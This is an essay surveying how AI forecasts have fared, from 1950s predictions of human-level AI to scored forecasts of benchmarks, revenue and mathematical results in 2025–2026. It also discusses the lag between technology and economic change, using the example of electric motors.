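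The shortest deadline is attributed to Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), though he may not have set it. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a Life magazine article about a robot, quoted Minsky as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Other researchers told Darrach that 15 years was more realistic. Darrach also predicted that a chess program called Mac Hack would probably "master the masters" in four or five years.

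| Claim | Due (margin ends) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer is chess champion | 1967 (1970) | Late: 1997 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer proves an important new theorem | 1967 (1970) | Late: year depends on what counts as important |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: critics value a computer's music | 1967 (1970) | Too vague to score |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: most psychological theories are about programs | 1967 (1970) | Failed |
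| Simon, 1960: machines can do any human work | 1980 (1986) | Unmet at its date |
| Good, 1965: ultraintelligent machine | 2000 (2011) | Unmet at its date |
| Minsky, 1970 (disputed): average human intelligence | 1978 (1981) | Unmet at its date |

The narrow predictions about chess and theorems came true late. The three general predictions were still unmet when their margins ended, and it is hard to say whether AI has met them since. Of the tasks on Minsky's list, for example, a chatbot can discuss Shakespeare and tell a joke, but it can't grease a car because it has no body.

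### How widespread the early optimism was

To study past AI forecasts, Muehlhauser (2016) read several histories of the field and traced many of the famous quotations to their sources. He puts the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. He concludes that some leading researchers did expect human-level AI within a few decades, but that people often exaggerate what they said.

Minsky denied the Life quotation at the time, and decades later he called it "made up". Muehlhauser has good reasons to doubt Darrach, who misspelled the robot Shakey's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that the robot could explore the moon for months by itself. According to one historian, it could barely get down a straight corridor. The eight-year deadline is in doubt, but Minsky was clearly an optimist. He wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

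A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field is a better measure of opinion. Of these, 27% expected computers to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years, or after 2022. Nearly three-quarters therefore expected a longer wait than Simon had in 1960. However, some researchers had already lost their early confidence by 1972, and nobody seems to have surveyed the field when optimism was at its height.

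There were also sceptics from the beginning. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. When Minsky said in a 1961 panel discussion that he would bet the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a long critique, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. Muehlhauser finds it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons, and thinks the AI researchers who replied often misrepresented it.

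Muehlhauser guesses that, as an outsider at the time, he might well have believed the optimists after fewer than 15 hours of reading, mostly of their work. After more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce, though he admits he can't be sure because he knows what happened.

Muehlhauser also rejects the common view that the 1980s brought a second wave of failed predictions of human-level AI. He found only three published forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, all of which extrapolated computing power. Companies in the 1980s were excited instead about expert systems, programs that copied specialists' decisions in a narrow field. By 1986, one such system was saving the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation about $40 million a year. Senior researchers worried about the hype, and in 1984 they coined the term "AI winter" to warn of a collapse.

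### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) gives a broader view of how forecasters behaved than a handful of quotations can. It uses 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter collected from the literature on behalf of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year to which someone gave a 50% chance, or the median answer of a group.

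Experts' predicted dates commonly differed by fifty years. The most common forecast horizon was 16 to 25 years, which accounted for 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) and partly fits the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala tested a theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

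Armstrong and Sotala thought experts had little chance of predicting well when AI would arrive. People learn to judge accurately when they get quick feedback, but someone who predicts AI in twenty years gets none for twenty years. Forecasters also did not know which new ideas AI would need. Armstrong and Sotala compared this to guessing when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis.

Their most striking finding was that experts and non-experts predicted similar timelines. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 34% put AI 16 to 25 years away, compared with 39% of the other 33. Fifteen predictions that had already failed had similar timelines.

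The comparison with laypeople was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. It had a column for how each person had reached the prediction, and exactly 62 predictions were marked "expert authority". That entry apparently covered both experts who gave no reasons beyond their own judgement and laypeople who relied on experts. Experts who offered a model or an argument went into the other group. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and I. J. Good each appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, attributed the error to a miscommunication about what the data meant, and pointed out that Grace could find it only because the data were public.

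Armstrong then recounted the predictions with the forecasters sorted by occupation. Researchers working on AGI appear separately from other AI researchers:

| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, with AGI researchers and futurists the most optimistic, but the samples are very small and the figures don't show which group is right. Grace had no time to repeat the original test with correct labels, so it is still unknown whether the experts in the collection forecast better than laypeople. The recount also gives less support to the joke about twenty years, because a 15-year window now holds the same 36% of predictions that Armstrong and Sotala had found in a ten-year one. The two counts may not use exactly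 the same predictions, however.

Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, cut the 95 predictions to 65 in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. It removed some large surveys that the original list had counted as single predictions, which gave the answers of dozens of researchers the same weight as one magazine quotation. It also removed duplicates, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and statements that were not about general AI.

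In the cleaned version, forecasts made before and after 2000 have similar horizons. Only the six made before 1980 stand out, because all six predicted AI in less than the median time of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability of this would be (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes that a larger early survey was not unusually optimistic, which supports Muehlhauser's view that a few prominent people made the early field look bolder than it was.

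The collection was still unrepresentative after cleaning. Muehlhauser sorted the 65 forecasts and found that 46 came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011–12. Many of the forecasters were easy to find because they moved in the same circles as the collectors, and a search among machine learning researchers might have found quite different dates.

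### Optimists in the field and optimists in print

AI Impacts tried to measure how much the dates in published AI forecasts had been shifted by two biases, the tendency of optimists to become experts and the tendency of early dates to get published. Its *Selection bias from optimistic experts* examines the first bias by comparing AGI researchers with other AI researchers. Among the collected forecasts made since 2000, the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI by 2033, and the median among other AI researchers was 2051, 18 years later. If people choose to work on AGI because they already think it is near, some of that gap is bias.

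Bias probably explains at most the whole gap, and it may explain less, because AGI researchers may also know something that others do not. AI Impacts could not separate the two explanations. Many AI forecasts made since 2020 have underestimated the pace of progress, so it is more plausible that some of the optimists' confidence came from knowledge. The medians are also uncertain because they come from 13 AGI researchers and 16 others.

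Early dates also have an advantage in getting published. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years usually has more reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a century. The mathematician Richard Bellman made a similar point more sharply in 1958, when he attacked Simon and Newell's predictions. His *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* offered would-be prophets a "Principle of Optimism": "Never make negative predictions."

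People who compile predictions can add to the distortion. Kurzweil bet the entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to convince people in conversation that it is human. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* reports that the original collection recorded Kurzweil's view as a prediction but left out Kapor's.

To estimate the size of the publication effect, AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys, which also collect answers from people who expect AI to take a long time. The surveys gave later dates in about half the comparisons and similar dates in the rest. AI researchers interviewed by Kruel gave a median date of 2062, compared with 2051 in public statements by similar people, but for AGI researchers the interviews gave a date two years earlier than the public statements. AI Impacts concludes that publication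 moves the median earlier by less than a decade. Surveys can also be skewed, because people choose whether to reply. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues tested for this in a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

### Why the failures do not give a success rate

The 15 failed forecasts in Armstrong and Sotala's collection count as one trial, because all of them were about the same event. Until human-level AI exists, every forecast whose date has passed is wrong, whoever made it and however good the reasoning was. The outcomes can't vary separately, so the correlation ρ in the formula for related cases is 1. Laplace's rule then gives the next forecast a 1/3 chance of being right, compared with 1/17, or 6%, if the failures were 15 separate trials.

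If human-level AI arrived in 2036, the success rate in AI Impacts' version would jump from zero to at least 50% without any change in the forecasters' skill. Of the forecasters who gave a date by which they thought AI was more likely than not to arrive, half named 2037 or later, and the on-schedule rule counts early arrivals as correct.

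## AI forecasts that came due in 2025 and 2026

Forecasts of narrower outcomes, such as a test score or a company's revenue, come due sooner than forecasts of human-level AI, and they don't all succeed or fail together. As recently as early 2026, Sarma and colleagues listed the lack of resolved AI forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, because nobody can check a forecaster's calibration without them. Enough have now come due for a first comparison. Forecasting panels and surveyed researchers mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, while the heads of AI companies mostly named dates that were too early.

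### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people spent four months answering questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy on short-range, mostly geopolitical questions, and 89 were experts. Hadshar explains that the organisers gave participants incentives both to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Participants made their last changes to their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

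The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that have come due. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3%, and AI experts 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated scores on three tests of language models: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). On average, superforecasters had given these four outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and AI experts 24.6%.

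The experts gave the Olympiad outcome 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, and they gave the other three outcomes 2.2 to 3.5 times the probability. These likelihood ratios measure how strongly the results favour the experts. A combined ratio of 3 or 4 is more realistic than the product of all four, about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better. All four outcomes depended on how fast language models would improve, so multiplying the ratios counts much the same evidence four times.

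The participants overestimated progress in physical technologies and underestimated it in software, much as in Kott and Perconti's results for military forecasts. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as the machines actually did.

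Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was a good deal more accurate, but still did not beat the trend rule. The institute notes that the questions favoured simple rules, because many concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Even so, Fye and colleagues had also found that trend lines were the best guide to timing.

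One of the tournament's questions about AGI is still open. Participants estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters' median was 1%, and the median of the five AI experts who answered was 9%.

### The LEAP panel

Since June 2025 the same institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and members of the public. The experts include heavily cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists.

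One of the first questions was about FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, about 300 in its main part, that the research organisation Epoch AI runs with funding from OpenAI. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a mathematician's account of the field, recalls that the best AI solved 2% of the problems when FrontierMath launched in December 2024, and that people expected machines to stay below 5% for years. Within months the scores were between 10% and 25%.

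*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the record was 19%, the median expert predicted 75% by the end of 2030 and the median member of the public predicted 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more by then. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the record reached 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, so AI passed the experts' 2030 figure in about a fifth of the time they had allowed.

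The panel made a similar mistake about programming. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% just after the survey closed. A reader of that article pointed out that the set had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five and earlier models had solved three between them, so its score overstates how much AI in general had improved. Todd gives a higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025, perhaps for a different set of problems, since the test's organisers keep changing them. On either figure, AI reached the median forecast for 2030 within weeks of the survey.

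Another question was about the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This exceeded the public's forecast and almost matched the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

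Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of $90 billion by the end of 2026. Todd writes that the total was already $100 billion by July.

The superforecasters have since changed their minds more than the experts have. The panel rated how important AI will be by 2040 on Nate Silver's ten-point scale, on which credit cards score 7 and electricity 8. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Superforecasters now also expect an eight-hour METR time horizon at 80% success by 2028, two years sooner than the experts do. Both groups think AGI has an 80% chance of arriving this century. If it does, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

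### Open problems in mathematics

Forecasters made their largest error about research mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. According to Todd, their median estimate was that AI would not solve a major open problem in mathematics until about 2054. The question's example was the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000, with a $1 million prize for each.

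AI solved one of them 21 months later. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced that an internal system had settled whether smooth fluid motion in three dimensions can break down, a question that had been open for about 90 years. The system proved that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can develop a singularity, a point where they stop being smooth, in a finite time. OpenAI also released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the result the same day, along with some controversy around it.

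On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on the same problem. Alpöge also released a proof that day of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. A group of independent mathematicians ran it through several checking programs and announced the next day that every step was valid. The Innovation Insights also reported the check in *AI-assisted proof of Riemann Hypothesis passes independent verification* (2026). In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala had used a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as their example of an event whose date nobody could predict.

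These were the most famous results of a year in which AI improved at every level of mathematics. At the 2025 Olympiad, every AI system failed the hardest problem. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that several systems got a perfect score of 42 in July 2026. Todd writes that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October.

Few forecasters expected this. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027. He had not expected AI to master FrontierMath so quickly, and he had thought there might be a wide gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and making new discoveries. He credits Eric Schmidt as one of the few who predicted it, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

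The LEAP panel also underestimated AI here, but the wording of its question makes the error hard to measure. The panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The median for 2030 was about 20% among both experts and superforecasters. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says so, which takes at least two years after publication. It took seven years in the one earlier case, the Poincaré conjecture. A proof published in September 2026 therefore can't count before September 2028, and it would count in 2033 if the wait were seven years again. The panel's 2027 forecast will almost certainly score as correct, and its 2030 forecast might, although AI had the ability in 2026. Dan Mayland,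 the superforecaster interviewed in that article, gave 2% for 2027 because of this rule and 40% for 2030.

The researchers' answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. Sarma and colleagues report that in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median date for machines to outperform people at every task was 2047. That is seven years before the date the 2024 respondents gave for solving a major open maths problem, which is only one of those tasks. The 2023 median for machines to take over all human jobs was 2116, down from 2164 a year earlier. A different group answered each year, but such gaps suggest that many respondents answered each question separately, without a consistent picture of how AI would develop. Sarma and colleagues add that wording alone can move the median by 10 to 15 years.

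### Forecasters who expected fast progress

One survey's forecasts for 2025 erred in both directions. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its followers to forecast AI progress over the coming year, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes most of them as junior AI professionals. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right for two of five tests, FrontierMath and a set of machine learning problems called RE-Bench. They were too low for tests of computer use and cybersecurity and too high for SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs to fix.

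While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%, and the organisers later added the new scores to the form. Some respondents therefore knew about the largest jump of the period before they answered, which helped them.

Respondents did worse outside the tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the form, which listed the starting figure as $4.7 billion when it was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion. Respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise to "high" its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological, chemical or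 nuclear weapons, and it did. They overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when about 0.6% did.

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest. Similarly, participants' accuracy on short-range questions in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. So far, a good record of predicting next year's test scores has been little help in deciding whose AGI date to believe.

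Forecasters on Metaculus, a site where anyone can enter a prediction, were too optimistic about the same test. The median forecast in *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was 65.7%, while the actual score was 40.7%. Together, the forecasters gave a 25% chance of a score below 52%. Only 15 people took part, so this is a weak counterexample.

The most detailed forecast of rapid AI progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It describes AI that automates AI research and then becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario's predictions for 2025, which they had helped to write. For each quantitative prediction, they compared the actual pace of progress with the pace in the scenario. For example, the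 scenario had a leading AI company reach a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached it in October, six months after publication, so progress on that measure was about a third as fast as in the scenario.

In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's. In July, with more data, they raised the estimate to about 75%, and Todd cites a later estimate of 70 to 90%. At 65%, a development that the scenario puts ten months away takes just over fifteen months, well beyond a 30% margin. At 75%, it takes a little over thirteen months and narrowly misses the margin. The scenario as a whole is on schedule, within that margin, if the true pace is above 77%, which is inside the latest range.

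Results varied widely around the average. Revenue grew slightly faster than in the scenario, and compute kept up in most respects. SWE-bench scores lagged, with a best result of 74.5% in mid-2025 against the scenario's 85%. The speed-up that AI gives to AI research was also behind, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo decided that they had overestimated it at the start. They preferred to average by category, which gives 58 to 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Choosing the less flattering figure counts in their favour because they were grading their own work.

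### Todd's scoring

The table sets forecasts against outcomes for each group.

| Forecasters | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance of AI gold at the Olympiad by 2025 | Gold in July 2025 | Too slow |
| AI experts, 2022 | 8.6% chance of the same | Gold in July 2025 | Too slow |
| Public, 2025 | FrontierMath: 50% by end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 | Too slow |
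| LEAP experts, 2025 | FrontierMath: 75% by end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 | Too slow |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro: 33% by end of 2030 | At least 33% around end of 2025 | Too slow |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | METR time horizon at 80% success: 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 | Probably too slow |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic revenue: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 | Too slow |
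| AI researchers, 2024 | Major open maths problem solved in about 2054 | September 2026 | Too slow |
| AI Digest respondents | FrontierMath: 40% by end of 2025 | 40.7% | Right |
| AI Digest respondents | Cybench (cybersecurity): 62% by end of 2025 | 82% | Too slow |
| AI Digest respondents | SWE-bench Verified: 88% by end of 2025 | 81% | Too fast |
| AI Digest respondents | Revenue of three AI companies: $16 billion by end of 2025 | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
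| Metaculus users | FrontierMath: 65.7% by end of 2025 | 40.7% | Too fast |
| *AI 2027* | SWE-bench Verified: 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too fast |
| *AI 2027* | Largest AI company's revenue: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion | Too slow |

In October 2026 Todd compared how well different groups had forecast AI progress over the previous 18 months. He judged that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

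Whether the delay is "little," as Todd puts it, depends on how we measure it. A claim that took 18 months instead of six was only a year late, which a government or an employer planning for the next decade could ignore. But it took three times as long as forecast, and the 30% margin on a six-month forecast runs out in less than eight months. It is also unclear how the rule applies to longer forecasts. If a leader says "five years," the result might come a year late or take fifteen years, and we can't tell which from claims about the next few months.

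Todd had something to gain from this conclusion, because he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics had accused him of believing company hype. But he also scored his own forecasts. Of the five formal ones he reports, three had outcomes within his stated ranges, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the previous year's faster progress would last or return to the older trend, so he often forecast something halfway between, but the faster trend continued. He also misjudged how quickly low scores would rise. If a score goes from 2% to 4% in a few months, someone who adds percentage points expects 6% and then 8% over the next two periods of the same length. If the score is doubling, it reaches 8% and then 16%, so a forecast that is close at first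 soon falls far behind.

A second scorer, the LessWrong forum contributor jessicata, got the opposite result. Each year she collects AI predictions and evaluates the ones that have come due. Eight of the eleven about 2025 overestimated AI progress. One person expected a new AI agent to replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. Another expected a score of 75% on a test called Humanity's Last Exam, but the best score was 37%. Marcus, who was wrong about mathematics, correctly predicted that no single system would do more than four of ten listed hard tasks by the end of the year.

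The two results are compatible because they cover different kinds of forecasters. Todd mostly scored panels, whose members answer whether or not they have anything exciting to say. The LessWrong list consists of predictions that somebody noticed, and its compiler warns that people who make notable short-range predictions tend to expect impressive AI. AI Impacts had found the same bias in older AI forecasts. Readers will therefore see mostly predictions that are too fast on social media and mostly ones that are too slow in expert surveys.

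### What company leaders said

| Claim | Made | Due (margin ends) | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | March 2025 | September 2025 (November 2025) | Missed |
| Altman: AI agents join the workforce | January 2025 | End of 2025 (spring 2026) | Partly met |
| Musk: AI smarter than any single human | December 2024 | End of 2025 (spring 2026) | Missed on the stricter reading |
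| Hassabis: a Millennium Prize Problem solved | Early 2025 | Mid-2026 (December 2026) | On schedule, but by OpenAI |
| Anthropic: "powerful AI" | March 2025 | Early 2027 (autumn 2027) | Open |
| Amodei: AI better than almost all humans at almost all things | January 2025 | End of 2027 (late 2028) | Open |
| Altman: AGI | January 2025 | January 2029 (spring 2030) | Open |
| Amodei: unemployment of 10–20% | May 2025 | May 2030 at the latest (late 2031) | Open |

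Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, said in March 2025 that "in 3 to 6 months" AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code". He did not say whose code he meant or how to measure it. The LessWrong compiler judged the claim false "in the relevant sense" and refused to count lines, since a trivial script can produce millions. One reader thought lines were the natural meaning, but noted that Amodei was talking about jobs, which suggests 90% of economically useful code. Another linked to an evaluation that found the claim false even for lines of code at Anthropic. By November 2025 the forecast had probably failed on all these readings. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, but they produce only a small part of the world's software.

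Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. They did join the workforce in programming. Lifland and Kokotajlo note that Anthropic's coding agent was earning revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year by September 2025, and that its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. Agents for everyday errands struggled to find users. National statistics show no sign that agents changed companies' output in 2025, so that part of the forecast failed if Altman meant companies in general. Strictly, the forecast could not be wrong, because he said only that these things might happen.

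In December 2024 Musk wrote that AI would increasingly likely surpass "the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025", and perhaps that of all humans by 2027 or 2028. If this means that AI would do every intellectual task better than any person, the forecast failed. As late as April 2026, the longest software tasks that AI completed with 80% success took a person an hour and a half. If it means only that AI performs well in more subjects than any one person, it was arguably true when he wrote it. On LessWrong, a similar statement of his was rated "mostly false", with the caveat that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. In 2025 Musk said that AI smarter than any human at anything might come that year and would come "next year for sure", which moved his date back by a year.

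According to Mayland, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said at the beginning of 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Prize Problem. Later press reports suggested that he meant the Navier–Stokes problem. A rival's AI system solved it about two months later than he had forecast, so his timing held up for AI but not for Google DeepMind. Mayland says that this remark influenced his own forecast more than anything else, and that he had to decide whether Hassabis was being serious.

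The most important forecast is still unresolved. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in "late 2026 or early 2027". It said these systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering. They would also use every computer interface that a human worker uses, reason independently for hours, days or weeks, and be able to "interface with the physical world".

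The verdict will depend on how strictly people read these conditions. One LessWrong reader argued that the first covers only tasks that a Nobel laureate could finish in days or perhaps weeks, since prize-winning discoveries take years. In mathematics, AI has now met the stricter reading, which includes work that takes years, by proving results that the best mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. It has no comparable record yet in biology or engineering. The last condition is even vaguer, because it could mean either sending instructions to laboratory equipment or doing a technician's work by hand.

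### Early capability, modest effects on the economy

Forecasters' errors varied with the level of arrival they were predicting. AI capabilities arrived earlier than forecasters expected, by decades in mathematics. The main exception was SWE-bench, where forecasters overestimated scores by only 7 to 10 points.

AI deployment was early or about on time. The clearest sign is revenue, which shows that people are paying to use AI. It beat the forecasts of superforecasters, AI Digest's respondents and *AI 2027*. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Use at work grew more modestly, but AI assisted with 5.7% of work by the end of 2025, above the 4% that most LEAP panellists expected.

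AI has not yet transformed the economy on a scale visible in national figures, and most forecasters predicted it would not. Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while, and he finds no large effect so far on GDP or employment. Murphy and colleagues likewise describe the overall effect on employment up to late 2025 as small, though they cite evidence that companies were hiring fewer beginners in the occupations most exposed to AI. They also cite the economist Jason Furman, who estimated that the AI boom accounted for roughly half of US economic growth in the first half of 2025. That growth came from companies spending on equipment and software, so it is weak evidence about whether AI made anyone more productive.

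The panel also expected slow change in the labour market over the longer term. The median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs to grow by 2% between January 2025 and December 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. About 7% of new staff at the 15 largest technology companies now have a year's experience or less, down from 15% in 2023, and the experts expected that share to stay about the same until 2040. Neither question separated the effect of AI from other causes. People who forecast revenue and test scores too low may be making the same mistake about jobs, but Amodei's claim of 10 to 20% unemployment would require a far larger change than any in the data so far.

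### Limits of the record

Almost all these outcomes date from a single period of unusually rapid improvement. Epoch AI found that progress sped up in 2024, and Todd's account of his errors shows that this made forecasters who expected fast progress look more skilled than those who relied on the older trend. If progress had returned to that trend in 2025, the forecasters who relied on it would have scored better, and the ranking of superforecasters, experts and company leaders might have been reversed.

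The questions were also closely related. They cover about a dozen measures of capability, from the Olympiad to SWE-bench, and the same few companies' models set nearly all the records. If the outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, twelve of them provide only as much information as 12 / (1 + 11 × 0.5), or fewer than two, independent results. That is enough to show that panels underestimated AI in this period, but not to establish how wrong they usually are.

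Finally, test scores are weak evidence of how well AI can do real work. Sarma and colleagues note that AI often reaches the top of a leading test within two years of its release, and that developers sometimes train their models on material containing the answers. Companies also tune models to do well on tests they plan to publicise. On RE-Bench, where 1 is human expert performance, the best AI had scored 1.13 by the end of 2025, on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI warns that this does not mean AI can take over AI research, because the tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, while real research involves several projects at once and millions of lines of code.

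## The time between a working technology and a changed economy

Many AI abilities arrived years before forecasters expected them, yet AI has hardly changed national figures for output or jobs. Electricity and computers had a similar delay, and economists have used those cases to estimate how long it lasts.

### Electric motors in factories

Power stations were running in New York and London by 1881, two years after the first practical light bulbs. But in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power driving machinery in American factories. Their share reached half around 1920, and manufacturing productivity jumped in the following years. In *Computer and Dynamo*, the economic historian Paul David used this history to explain why computers had raised productivity so little by about 1990.

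The delay came from the way people built factories. According to an article on History News Network, a steam-powered factory ran its whole production line from one huge engine, through drive belts that all turned at the same speed. Builders stacked the floors around the engine, and owners had to arrange the work along the belts. When owners first bought electric motors, they often replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept everything else, which gained them very little.

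The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. Factories no longer needed heavy overhead shafts, so they could be light, single-storey buildings with machines arranged to suit the flow of materials. Owners had to put up new buildings to get these benefits, and David argues that few had reason to while the old ones still worked. Architects and engineers also needed years of practice with the new designs.

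David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, find that factories designed around electric motors saved on buildings and equipment while raising output per worker. David estimated that the spread of motors accounted for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s. Changes in management and economic conditions also contributed.

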